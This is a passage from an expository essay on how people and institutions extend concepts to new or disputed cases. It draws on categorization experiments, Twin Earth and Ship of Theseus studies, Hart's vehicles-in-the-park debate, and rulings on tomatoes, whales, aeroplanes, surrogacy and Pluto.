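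People can also move between groups. Verheyen and colleagues asked sixty students to judge six categories twice, a month apart. The students switched criteria in 67 of 360 possible cases, so they kept the same criteria about 81 per cent of the time. Because each student had six chances to switch, 73 per cent of them switched for at least one category. The researchers had deliberately chosen categories for which people were known to use different criteria, which probably made switching more common than usual.

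A student who usually thinks of fish as animals with fins and tails, but sometimes as seafood, has at least two ways of applying the word. Other people have them too, but one comes to mind more readily for her than for them. She therefore has neither a single firm concept of fish nor the same fuzzy one as everyone else.

Some of these differences have recognizable causes. Verheyen and colleagues cite findings that tall people set a higher threshold for calling someone tall, and that more educated people apply category words more conservatively. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* (Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms, 2019) reports that the criteria people use, and how strictly they apply them, both vary with age.

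### Disagreement about clear cases

If people disagreed only because some cases are hard, they should agree about the easy ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested this using cartoon faces with adjustable eyes, mouths and other features. They first had 253 people create the faces. Each person saw a face, used a slider to change one feature, and unknowingly passed the result to the next person, who changed another. In some chains, people tried to make the face as happy as possible, and in others as sad as possible. In a third set, they tried to make it as unclear as they could whether the face was happy.

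Another 684 people rated how strongly the faces expressed happiness, sadness and four other emotions. The researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative scores and measured the distance between people's scores. The average distance was 0.88 for the ambiguous faces, 0.72 for the happy ones and 0.71 for the sad ones. Ambiguity therefore increased disagreement, but people also disagreed a good deal about the unambiguous faces. Ratings of happiness alone varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

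People's judgments varied less when a label plainly did not fit, as when they judged how sad a happy face was. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not. They conclude that people disagree both because some cases are ambiguous and because people's concepts differ.

The second conclusion needs care because people were rating intensity. One person may call a smiling face extremely happy and another moderately happy, though both would answer "yes" if asked whether it was happy. Both people's concepts would then apply to that face. People also rated each face only once, so some of the variation in their ratings may have been momentary.

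### Whether conversation removes the differences

People who talk to each other may be able to overcome such differences if they notice them. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, found that people are better at anticipating disagreement than the guesses about finches suggest. They asked 485 people which of 88 colours they most associated with words such as "lemon" and "fairness", and how strongly they expected others to share their choice. Across the words, expected and actual agreement correlated at 0.88.

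The two findings are compatible. A high correlation shows that people know others are more likely to share their colour for "lemon" than for "fairness", but for every word they might still overestimate how many others share it. Agreement also varied enormously between words, which makes the words easier to rank correctly.

Participants chose a colour for each word twice. For words that people disagreed on, individuals also tended to choose two quite different colours. Even so, one person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of two different people.

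Murthy and colleagues then had 107 pairs of people play a game. Both players saw the same four words, and one of them, the speaker, tried to convey a particular word by sending a colour. The listener guessed the word, and then both found out whether the guess was right. The players swapped roles after each round and went through the same words six times. For words with widely varying associations, accuracy rose from about 54 to 78 per cent. For words with more commonly shared associations, it rose from about 67 to 91 per cent. (Guessing at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time.)

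When the players chose colours for the words again after the game, partners' choices were closer than before, but only for words used in the game. Both partners had moved towards each other, though the one who spoke second moved further and ended up nearer to the first speaker's original colour than to her own. As with Wilson's islanders and the aeroplane, the chance order of events influenced what people settled on.

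The game made coordination easier than it often is in ordinary life. After every guess, the players learned which word was right, and they earned money for success. Two people arguing about whether chess is a sport are never shown a correct answer. Each may learn what the other means by "sport" without changing what she herself counts as one. And if, like the workers in the finch experiment, they assume that most people share their view, they may never discover that they use the word differently.

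Successful conversation is therefore weak evidence that a community has a common answer. In the colour game, every pair could have reached agreement even if different pairs agreed on different colours. Murthy and colleagues did not test whether players kept their new associations with other partners, and they expect that a lasting change would require repeated use with many partners. People have long used the word "sport" with many partners and still disagree about whether chess is one, perhaps because they seldom need to agree. When they do need to, as when a government decides which clubs may receive money for sport, someone has to make a ruling.

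## Experiments with imagined and transformed cases

Familiar items such as chess and olives cannot show how people extend a concept when they have no usage to follow. Experimenters have therefore described things that nobody has met, such as a bird that turns into something like an insect, or a cat that turns out to be a robot. They borrowed many of these stories from philosophers, who had usually relied on their own reactions and those of their colleagues.

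### Turning one animal into another

In work published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that changes step by step until it looks exactly like a skunk. As JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes the story, the animal ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk too. Keil then asked the children which of the two it was. Younger children went by the animal's new appearance, but older children said that its kind had not changed, according to Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*. Keil got the same result with a horse painted to look like a zebra. (JoVE recommends testing children aged 5, 7 and 9 to see the change.)

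Children's answers to Keil's stories converged as they got older, but his stories are fairly easy for anyone who thinks an animal's kind depends on what is inside it. Paint and surgery leave a horse's or a raccoon's parents, chromosomes and most of its organs unchanged. When Barton and Komatsu described a horse that looked the same but whose chromosomes had changed, people no longer counted it as a horse.

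Lance Rips, also in 1989, imagined deeper changes. In one story, toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into one that looks and behaves like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like offspring. People rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. In another story, creatures called sorps, which resemble birds, naturally mature into insect-like doons. People rated a young sorp as more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect. Psychologists often cited these results as evidence for essentialism, the view that people think a hidden essence, not appearance, determines an animal's kind.

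Hampton and his co-authors noticed that when people rated what the creatures were likely to be, the average was close to the middle of the scale. This could mean that everyone was unsure, that people were answering at random, or that two groups firmly disagreed. To find out which, they gave 32 Princeton students 16 similar stories and a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind). After an accident, the creatures scored 8.5 for the kind they were typical of and 4.8 for the kind they were likely to be.

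Few students held a middling view, despite the figure of 4.8. Twelve consistently said that an accident had changed the creature's kind, and the other twenty said that it had not. Those twenty disagreed about creatures that changed by growing up. Nine assigned both stages of the creature's life to the kind it resembled when young, five assigned both to the kind it resembled as an adult, and three said that it changed kind as it matured. The remaining three followed no single pattern.

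In the researchers' second experiment, each student rated either which kind the creature was typical of or which kind it was, but not both. In the third, students at the University of Georgia chose between the two kinds before and after the creature changed, and some read stories that did not mention offspring.

| Procedure | People judging the creature's kind | Said its kind changed with its appearance | Said an accident left its kind the same | No clear pattern |
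|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person rates both typicality and kind | 32 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Each person answers only one sort of question | 32 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Each person picks a kind before and after the change | 46 | 37 | 6 | 3 |
| The same, with no mention of offspring | 47 | 46 | 1 | 0 |

Hampton and colleagues think that asking the same person both questions encouraged different answers, since giving the same answer to both throughout might seem uncooperative. They had expected the third procedure to make people more reluctant to say that an animal had changed its kind, and they could not explain why it did the opposite. The students came from a different university and used a computer instead of a paper booklet, so the wording may not be the cause. Individuals answered consistently from story to story, but the proportion who thought the creature had changed its kind rose from 38 to 80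 per cent between the first experiment and the third. Only 7 of the 110 people who read about offspring gave the pattern of answers that Rips had considered typical.

The last row of the table helps to explain why some people thought the creature was still a bird. Most of them seem to have treated its bird-like offspring as evidence that its genes had survived. If they had believed that no accident could turn a bird into an insect, they would have given the same answer whether or not the story mentioned offspring.

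The students who said that the creature had changed may have considered more than its looks. Ten of the twelve in the first experiment mentioned offspring or the cause of the change when explaining at least some of their answers. One wrote, "Ability to make a web is the key to an animal being a spider." Hampton and colleagues suggest that such people inferred from the creature's new behaviour that its inner workings had also changed. If so, the two sides disagreed partly about the facts. The stories didn't describe what the waste had done to the creature's nervous system, so readers had to imagine this. Two people could share a concept of birds and still give different answers because they imagined different creatures.

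### Tea, salt water and robot cats

*Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested whether people use the word "water" for liquids that they think contain a lot of H<sub>2</sub>O, as they might if the word simply refers to H<sub>2</sub>O. In four experiments with 159 undergraduates, people's estimates of how much H<sub>2</sub>O various liquids contain did not account well for which ones they call water. On average, they thought that tea was 91 per cent H<sub>2</sub>O and salt water only 83 per cent, although they call only the second one water (averages given in Tobia, Newman and Knobe, *Water is and is not H2O*). Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for also seem to matter.

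One could reply that people call tea "tea" because that is more informative, and that they would agree it is mostly water. What people call something isn't always what they think it is, since they can use the name "poison oak" without believing the plant is an oak. The liquids Malt studied were also familiar. Her results show that people's established use of "water" does not follow chemistry closely, which is a reason to doubt that chemistry alone would decide what they call a new liquid.

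*Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (Braisby, Franks and Hampton, 1996) tested a case invented by Putnam, in which scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought people would go on calling them cats, and would be right to, because the word had always referred to those creatures, whatever they were. His view also implies that if only one supposed cat turned out to be a robot, it was never a cat, because it lacks the nature that the others share.

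Twenty-eight London students read both versions, with a pet called Tibby as the robot, along with similar stories about water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. They judged several statements about each story true or false. Averaged over all seven kinds of thing, students accepted statements like "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" 87 per cent of the time when all cats were robots and 49 per cent of the time when Tibby was the only one. So what the other cats were like made a large difference, as Putnam's view predicts.

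In the story where all cats were robots, students also accepted opposite statements, such as "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars", 38 per cent of the time. Since 87 per cent said that she was a cat, some students must have contradicted themselves. They did so for 31 per cent of these pairs of statements, and for 34 per cent in the story where Tibby was the only robot. In a second experiment with 37 students, the figures were 15 and 20 per cent. Most of these students said that nobody could consistently give such answers, but they contradicted themselves about as often as the rest.

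Braisby and colleagues conclude that people don't share Putnam's intuition and that a word like "cat" has different senses in different contexts. Someone who uses "cat" for the particular creatures we have always called cats will say that Tibby is one, while someone who uses it for furry mammals of a certain kind will say that she isn't. A student who switched senses between statements would not really be contradicting herself.

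Their figures can also be read more favourably to Putnam. Excluding the contradictory pairs about a world of robot cats, 84 per cent of the pairs in the first experiment and 89 per cent in the second matched his answer. Very few students consistently denied that the robots were cats. Some of the contradictions may also have arisen because each statement awkwardly makes two claims. A student who knows that Tibby is a robot may agree with "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot" because the second half is obviously right. However, the students were much more divided about a single robot cat. In the second experiment, their answers consistently fit Putnam's view only 47 per cent of the time.

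### More than two answers about Twin Earth

Philosophers generally treated Putnam's Twin Earth as an easy case and reported that XYZ, the liquid there, is not water. In 2018, Corcoran asked ordinary people about this case and similar ones involving gold and tigers, and their answers clustered at both ends of the scale.

Tobia and his co-authors suspected that many people would accept both answers if they could. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who showed they had understood the story. Participants could say that the liquid was water, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was water but also a sense in which it was "not truly water at all". Other participants read about a liquid that differed from water in both appearance and chemistry. The last column of the table shows how many of them still chose the two-sense answer.

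| Substance or animal | "It is" | "It is not" | "In one sense yes, in another no" | Two-sense answer when appearance differed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% | 19% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% | 25% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% | 15% |

The two-sense answer was the most popular for all three, and the philosophers' answer never got more than 37 per cent. However, the last column shows that some people choose the two-sense answer even when there is little reason to. Perhaps they like an option that sounds thoughtful and commits them to little. In a follow-up, another 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the two-sense answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When the thing looked the same, agreement averaged 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.4 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

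Lukewarm agreement with both halves could mean that "water" has two senses, one for liquids that look and behave like water and another for H<sub>2</sub>O. It could also mean that the word has one sense, to which appearance and chemistry both contribute, and that the new liquid is a borderline case. Only the first explanation guarantees an answer once people say which sense they mean. Tobia and colleagues favour the first but acknowledge the second. They suggest testing the second by asking people whether a man who is 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another. If people agree that he is, the two-sense answer may just be a way of saying "more or less".

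Earlier and later experiments give less support to the idea of two senses. Devitt and Porter report in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) that when Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja offered people the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" in similar cases in 2009, only 17 per cent chose it. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments in which ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports tests of 600 people, using three sets of questions, that did not confirm the two-sense view. The results fitted the view that only underlying nature matters. Researchers have now found support for most of the possible positions, which suggests that people's verdicts on Twin Earth depend a good deal on which questions they are asked.

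Verdicts also depend on the situation. Tobia and colleagues told some people that a university had to give its students water for a science test, and others that a town required residents to get approval before creating a pool of water at home. People were more willing to count the liquid from Twin Earth as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

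The researchers found the same pattern with a more realistic case, a laboratory's genetically modified salmon. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. It is less clear that the context brought out two senses of "salmon", because the story included a laboratory report that practically gave participants the answer. The report stated that the fish belonged to a different scientific category but that this didn't matter for any other purpose.

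### The repaired boat and the rebuilt one

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors gradually replace every plank of a ship, and somebody keeps the old planks and puts them back together. Thomas Hobbes pointed out that there would then be two ships, each with a claim to be the same ship as the original.

Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, turned this into a story about John and his rowboat, Drifter. They translated it into 17 languages and gave it to 2,722 people in 22 countries. Of the 2,426 who answered a comprehension question correctly, 64 per cent said Drifter was the boat John had kept repairing, and the rest chose the boat he had rebuilt from the old planks.

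Answers varied widely between places. In Italy, 82 per cent chose the repaired boat. In Mongolia, the split was 50–50, and the samples from Bulgaria, Spain, the UK and Indonesia were also too evenly divided to show a clear preference. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71 per cent chose the rebuilt boat, as did 63 per cent of a small sample of Bedouins in Israel. The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that even studies like these, which find significant differences between groups, show that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly similar. Most of the samples did lean towards the repaired boat. But if the researchers had recruited more people in traditional societies, the worldwide majority might have shrunk or disappeared.

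People who chose the repaired boat were on average 79 per cent certain of their answer, and so were people who chose the rebuilt one. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more divided. Of those who got no questions right, 76 per cent chose the repaired boat, compared with 58 per cent of those who got three right. If reflection led people towards one answer, one would expect those who did better on the test to agree more. However, this compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone would change their mind by thinking longer.

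Rose and colleagues concluded that the story leaves people torn. Critics objected that their evidence showed only that people disagree with each other, which could happen even if no individual felt pulled both ways. The study had given participants no way to say they felt torn. In *Two Ships of Theseus*, Dranseika added the options "both" and "neither" in five small online studies of British and American participants. "Both" was the most popular answer in every study, chosen by 44 to 71 per cent of participants.

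Participants in these studies also had to say which boat was the better candidate if they could choose only one. When John's friends wanted to borrow Drifter for an outing, 66 per cent chose the repaired boat. When they wanted it for an exhibition in a maritime museum, 50 per cent did. In a shorter story, in which enthusiasts reassembled the old parts of a ship built in 1900, 32 per cent chose the repaired ship. Different people took part in each study, but differences this large make it hard to say which boat people think is the original. In the first study, people who had answered "both" had a typical confidence of 65 per cent when forced to choose, compared with 90 per cent for people who had already picked one boat.

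Some of Rose and colleagues' fairly confident participants may likewise have seen merit in both answers and picked the one that the story made slightly more attractive. Because they had to choose between two boats, they would have been counted simply as favoring the one they picked.

### Whether people are guessing what the experimenter means

A participant asked whether a robot from Mars is a cat may reasonably wonder what the experimenter is getting at. She may look for clues in the wording, or assume that two similar questions must have different answers. Her answer would then show how she interpreted the questionnaire rather than how she would use the word "cat" if she met such a robot. Pairing questions about typicality and kind affects people's answers, which is good evidence that this sometimes happens.

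Devitt and Porter came to a similar conclusion after asking participants to write their own statements, because they thought true-or-false questions gave people wording they might not have chosen themselves. Their story concerned the catoblepas, an animal that medieval scholars described as a bull with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. In the story, historians discover that the scholars had been looking at wildebeest. Catoblepases exist, and are wildebeest, if a word refers to whatever its first users were observing, but they have never existed if it refers to whatever fits the description.

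Devitt and Porter hoped that people's own statements would support the first view, but their experiments found evidence for both views, and participants contradicted each other and themselves. They blame the test, arguing that people who contradict themselves in this way have not mastered the word, and that experimenters should stop using unfamiliar terms and fantastical stories.

This is convincing for "catoblepas", which most participants had presumably never seen before, but less so for "cat". The London students had certainly mastered that word, and many of them still contradicted themselves. The objection about "cat" has to be that the story was too strange. But the students in Braisby and colleagues' second experiment gave the task an average difficulty rating of only 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Braisby and colleagues also point out that Putnam and Kripke had appealed to people's intuitions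 about exactly these stories. If the stories are too strange to reveal how students use words, it isn't obvious why philosophers' reactions to them should count for more.

Of the 32 Princeton students, 26 followed one of four patterns in at least three out of every four stories of each type, when chance would have produced no more than 12 such students. They could also give relevant reasons for their answers. Both findings suggest that they weren't just guessing, but a student could have guessed what the experimenter meant on the first page and kept to that guess for the rest of the booklet. Hampton and colleagues did not test the students again weeks later, which would have helped to show whether their answers reflected lasting views about animals.

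Devitt and Porter study how established words refer, so they can reasonably ask experimenters to use ordinary words in ordinary situations. Researchers who study how people extend concepts to novel cases can't fully follow that advice, because a case unlike anything people have met will always seem somewhat strange. They can still use several wordings, let people give more than one answer, and ask again later. They can also look at real cases that were new when they arose, where people had practical reasons to care about the answer and more than a few minutes to think about it.

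## How law and science have settled new cases

A judge who cannot tell whether a statute covers some new thing still has to rule for one side. To explain what judges do then, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. In the 1958 version, quoted in *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020), the rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thought that a general word such as "vehicle" must have "a core of settled meaning", since otherwise nobody could use it to communicate a rule. Around the core is what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, which have only some features of the standard case.

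In his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart explained the penumbra partly by the limits of foresight. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet there matters more than people's wish to drive through it. If nobody on the council thought of electric toy cars, it has not decided whether quiet also matters more than children's fun. A judge faced with a toy car must choose between these interests, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. In Hart's view, judges in such cases make a little new law.

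Waismann described strange creatures and asked what people would call them. Zeifert points out that Hart worked in the opposite direction, starting with a word in a rule and asking what it covers. Doubts arise much more easily that way. Everybody knows what to call roller skates, but it is unclear whether a rule about vehicles covers them.

### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without considering its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but on a pedestal it endangers nobody, and Fuller thought it obvious that the rule allows the memorial.

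He also described a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes off sitting upright while waiting for a late train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow for the night, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept in the station, though the rule makes more sense as a ban on what the second was doing.

A defender of Hart can answer that the park rule does forbid the memorial, and that the council therefore has reason to change the rule or allow an exception. Both sides agree that the truck is a vehicle, but they disagree about how far that determines whether the rule forbids it.

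Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, denied that judges make new law in hard cases. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that this principle was already part of the law, so the judges had found the right answer rather than created it. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who works out which principles best fit and justify all the earlier law and applies them to the case before him.

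Dworkin's view allows words to have vague boundaries. Suppose a legal system has a principle that vague criminal laws apply only to clear cases. It may then be indeterminate whether a toy car is a vehicle, yet certain that its owner has committed no crime. A difficulty for Dworkin is that two judges with Hercules's abilities might disagree about which principles best justify the law, because they disagree about what is just. He believed one of them would be right, and that ties would be rare in a developed legal system. But even if he was correct, his argument answers legal questions and doesn't settle what counts as a vehicle.

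### Letter and spirit in experiments

Hart and Fuller relied on their own sense of what a rule forbids. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) reports four studies that tested other people's sense of this. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs to spare his customers any nuisance, after one jumped, ran about and barked. They then judged several incidents and rated, from 1 to 7, whether what a customer brought was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

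| What the customer brought | Was it a dog? | Did it bother others? | Said it broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looked like a toy | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

People had no doubt that the guide dog was a dog, but they split almost evenly on whether it broke the rule. Disagreement about whether something breaks a rule is therefore not good evidence of disagreement about a word in the rule. The owner's stated purpose doesn't explain the split either, since 90 per cent of people said that the quiet dog broke the rule, though it bothered customers about as little as the guide dog did. Perhaps people thought that a blind customer has a right to bring a guide dog, whatever the owner wants.

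The second study used four rules and 200 volunteers. When an action went against both the wording of a rule and its purpose, 93 per cent said it broke the rule. The figure was 62 per cent for actions that went against only the wording, 22 per cent for those against only the purpose, and 4 per cent for those against neither. The one exception was the rule about vehicles in the park. The researchers had used a toy car as their example of a harmless vehicle, and most people did not think a toy car was a vehicle.

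A law's wording mattered less when it was unclear how the wording applied. In the third study, 175 volunteers considered 24 debatable cases, such as a driver who dictates a message to his phone under a law against sending text messages while driving. Some judged whether he broke the law, others whether he sent a text message while driving, and others whether he deserved blame. Across the cases, judgments about the law correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the wording (0.55).

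The fourth study, in which 364 volunteers judged clear cases, found that people gave more weight to a rule's wording when they also rated the person's blameworthiness. On a scale from 1 to 7 for whether the rule was broken, volunteers who did not rate blame gave an average of 3.5 both to harmless breaches of the wording and to harmful evasions of it. Those who also rated blame gave harmless breaches an average of 4.6 and harmful evasions about 3.5. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who have already said what they think of the person's conduct take the question about the rule to be about its wording. Their results do not show whether purpose is part of people's concept of a rule or only interferes when they apply it.

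*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen 2022) reports related experiments with 5,794 people. In a survey across 15 countries, people generally relied more on the letter of a rule than on its spirit, to a degree that varied markedly by country. Legal experts were more likely than other people to set aside their moral opinion of what someone had done. In another experiment, pairs of players who could not communicate kept more closely to the literal meaning of rules when they had an incentive to interpret them the same way. People who disagree about what is right can still expect each other to notice a rule's literal meaning. They may therefore prefer that meaning partly because they need to agree, even when nobody thinks it gives the best answer.

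### What judges and dictionaries count as a vehicle

Applying a rule literally produces agreement only if people agree on what its words mean. American judges often say that they apply the "ordinary meaning" of a statute, and many look for it in dictionaries. In *The Corpus and the Critics*, Lee and Mouritsen (2021) recall proposing a decade earlier that judges also search large collections of texts, because the traditional tools had shortcomings. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) compared the results of both methods with the answers people gave from their own understanding.

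Tobia's main experiment involved 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 online workers, who considered 25 things ranging from buses to crutches. Some said whether each thing was a vehicle. Others worked from a dictionary definition ("a means of carrying or transporting something") or from news extracts and a list of words that often appear near "vehicle". To stop these last two groups from using what they already knew, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with a made-up word, "ailac".

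Judges, students and online workers gave very similar answers when they relied on their own understanding. All three groups split about evenly over whether a wooden canoe is a vehicle, so legal training had not settled the question for the judges. Since each person answered only once, it is unclear how firmly they held their views about canoes.

The dictionary definition led people to count more things as vehicles, and the news extracts led them to count fewer. Most judges who used the definition counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. Among those who used the news extracts, only 68 per cent counted a bus and about four in five rejected aeroplanes. Every judge who relied on her own understanding counted a bus. In a separate experiment, Tobia asked people how typical a vehicle each of ten things was, and whether it was technically a vehicle. Answers based on the news extracts closely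 matched the typicality ratings (a correlation of 0.93), and answers based on the dictionary closely matched judgements of what was technically a vehicle (0.95).

Tobia calculated that someone who relied on either tool alone to find the ordinary meaning would usually have an error rate of 20 to 35 per cent. The rate depends on what share of people must accept something before it falls within the ordinary meaning, and people's answers don't show what that share should be. For judges with a dictionary, the error rate was 30 per cent if half of people had to accept it and 51 per cent if nine tenths did.

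Tobia acknowledges that these error rates do not show how often courts go wrong. A judge who reads news extracts about vehicles already knows the word and will not conclude that a bus isn't a vehicle. But with a new invention, she is closer to the position of the people who read about ailacs, because nobody has written about the invention yet. Tobia uses "Nonappearance Fallacy" to mean inferring that a word does not apply to something because no text in the collection applies it to that thing.

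Real disputes often concern longer passages. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) showed 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people the wording from 180 disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. On average, 77 per cent of the lawyers and 75 per cent of the others chose the more popular reading. The court had sided with the majority of lawyers in 143 disputes and with the majority of other people in 139. Language models predicted the majority's reading about as well as the judges had.

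With a split of 75 to 25, two people picked at random would agree only 62.5 per cent of the time. Yet non-lawyers were on average 86.5 per cent certain of their own reading. When judges relied on the traditional rule of thumb that a general term at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, an average of only 39 per cent of non-lawyers agreed with them.

### The tomato and the whale

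In 1886, a firm run by the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The American tariff put a duty of 10 per cent on vegetables but let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged the duty, and the firm sued to get its money back. At the trial, lawyers read out dictionary definitions of "fruit", "vegetable" and "tomato", then of "pea", "cucumber", "potato" and "cabbage". Two men who had sold produce for thirty years testified that the words had no special meaning in their trade.

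In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that tomatoes were vegetables. Justice Horace Gray granted that botanists call them fruit, as they do cucumbers and beans. But he wrote that in "the common language of the people" they are vegetables, which people grow in kitchen gardens and eat with the main part of dinner, not for dessert. The judges relied on their own knowledge of English, without a survey of shoppers, and treated the dictionaries as an aid to memory.

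The court presented its ruling as a discovery about usage, and cooks surely did treat tomatoes as vegetables. But "fruit" had two established uses, and the tomatoes were duty-free under one and taxable under the other. The court chose between them by applying a legal convention that words in a tariff have their everyday sense unless the trade has a special one. Both uses survived the ruling, and many people still call a tomato a fruit when they have botany in mind. The European Union's rules on jam also count tomatoes, and even carrots, as fruit.

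New Yorkers had argued over a similar question in 1818, after the state began to require the inspection of fish oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued a merchant named Samuel Judd, who had bought three casks of uninspected whale oil. Judd's chief witness, the naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill, testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Carl Linnaeus had classed whales as mammals in 1758, but most people still called them fish. Oil dealers used "fish oil" to mean a different product from whale oil.

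The jury in *Maurice v. Judd* took about fifteen minutes to find for the inspector. If most New Yorkers did count whales as fish, the jury correctly reported the community's answer. The legislature soon exempted whale oil from inspection, which solved the practical problem but left open what a fish is. General usage later moved slowly towards Mitchill's view. The narrator of *Moby-Dick*, published in 1851, still insists that the whale is a fish.

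A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any group based on common ancestry that includes both lungfish and salmon also includes cows and whales. This makes it hard to argue, as someone who follows Putnam might, that the jury was wrong all along because "fish" had always referred to a natural group that leaves out whales. More plausibly, biology lessons gradually replaced one concept, roughly that of a finned creature that lives in water, with another that takes account of how an animal breathes and feeds its young.

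### Aeroplanes and surrogate mothers

Aeroplanes, unlike whales and tomatoes, were still fairly new when they became the subject of a court case. In 1919, Congress made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle that does not run on rails. A court convicted William McBoyle under this law over a stolen aeroplane that had travelled from Illinois to Oklahoma.

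The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1931. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted that one can use "vehicle" for something that flies. But he held that the law's wording brought to mind things that move on land, and that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. His reasoning resembles the principle about vague criminal laws that would let Dworkin find a legal answer even if the word's meaning did not supply one. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945. Ordinary usage was not limited to things that move on land, since most people in Tobia's first experiment said that an aeroplane is a vehicle.

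Surrogacy required courts to apply the word "mother" in a case that earlier speakers could hardly have foreseen. In 1990, Anna Johnson gave birth in California to a child conceived from the egg and sperm of Crispina and Mark Calvert, who had arranged to raise him. Both women claimed to be his mother. State law accepted both giving birth and a genetic relationship as evidence of motherhood, and its drafters had not provided for a case in which one woman gave birth to a child who was genetically related to another. The California Supreme Court decided in 1993 that Crispina Calvert was the mother because she was the one who had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child.

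By contrast, a British statute of 1990 makes the woman who carries a child its legal mother, whoever supplied the egg. Lawmakers in Britain and judges in California had inherited much the same word but gave opposite answers, rather like Wilson's two groups of islanders. It is hard to find anything in the earlier use of "mother" that would make either answer a mistake. Both were decisions, and the Californian one rested on intention rather than on either of the two roles that medicine had separated. Ordinary speakers often avoid the choice by saying "surrogate mother" or "genetic mother".

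### The vote on Pluto

Astronomers called Pluto a planet from its discovery in 1930, although they had no formal definition of "planet". Starting in 1992, they found many other icy bodies in the same part of the solar system, and in 2005 they announced one, later named Eris, that seemed to be larger than Pluto. They could not easily call Pluto a planet without calling Eris one too.

In August 2006, a committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed that a planet is a body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a moon, and has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape. Pluto would have remained a planet, and Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon would have become planets, for a total of twelve. Many astronomers at the union's meeting in Prague objected. Eight days after the proposal, they voted for a definition that also required a planet to have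 cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which left only eight planets. About 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted. They also rejected a proposal to treat "dwarf planets", the new class that included Pluto, as one kind of planet.

The extra condition had a basis in fact. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated that Mars has about 5,000 times the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours. This wide gap between the eight planets and everything else is the sort of natural division that Lewis thought could fix what a word means. But roundness also marks a real difference, since bodies massive enough to be round can develop layers and complex geology, and some planetary scientists still prefer it as the criterion. Astronomers discovered both differences but had to choose which one would define a planet.

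The draft and the final definition were both intelligible ways to continue using "planet", which suggests that the question of whether Pluto was a planet had no answer until the vote. One could argue that past practice had already settled it. Astronomers counted Ceres as a planet after its discovery in 1801, then reclassified it as an asteroid when they found many similar bodies nearby, and demoting Pluto followed the same pattern. But the committee's draft would have made Ceres a planet again, so at least some experts did not think that this precedent bound them.

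Most schoolbooks and newspapers soon adopted the new count. Legislators in New Mexico, where Pluto's discoverer had lived, declared in 2007 that Pluto would be a planet whenever it passed over their state.

### Disputes that never arise

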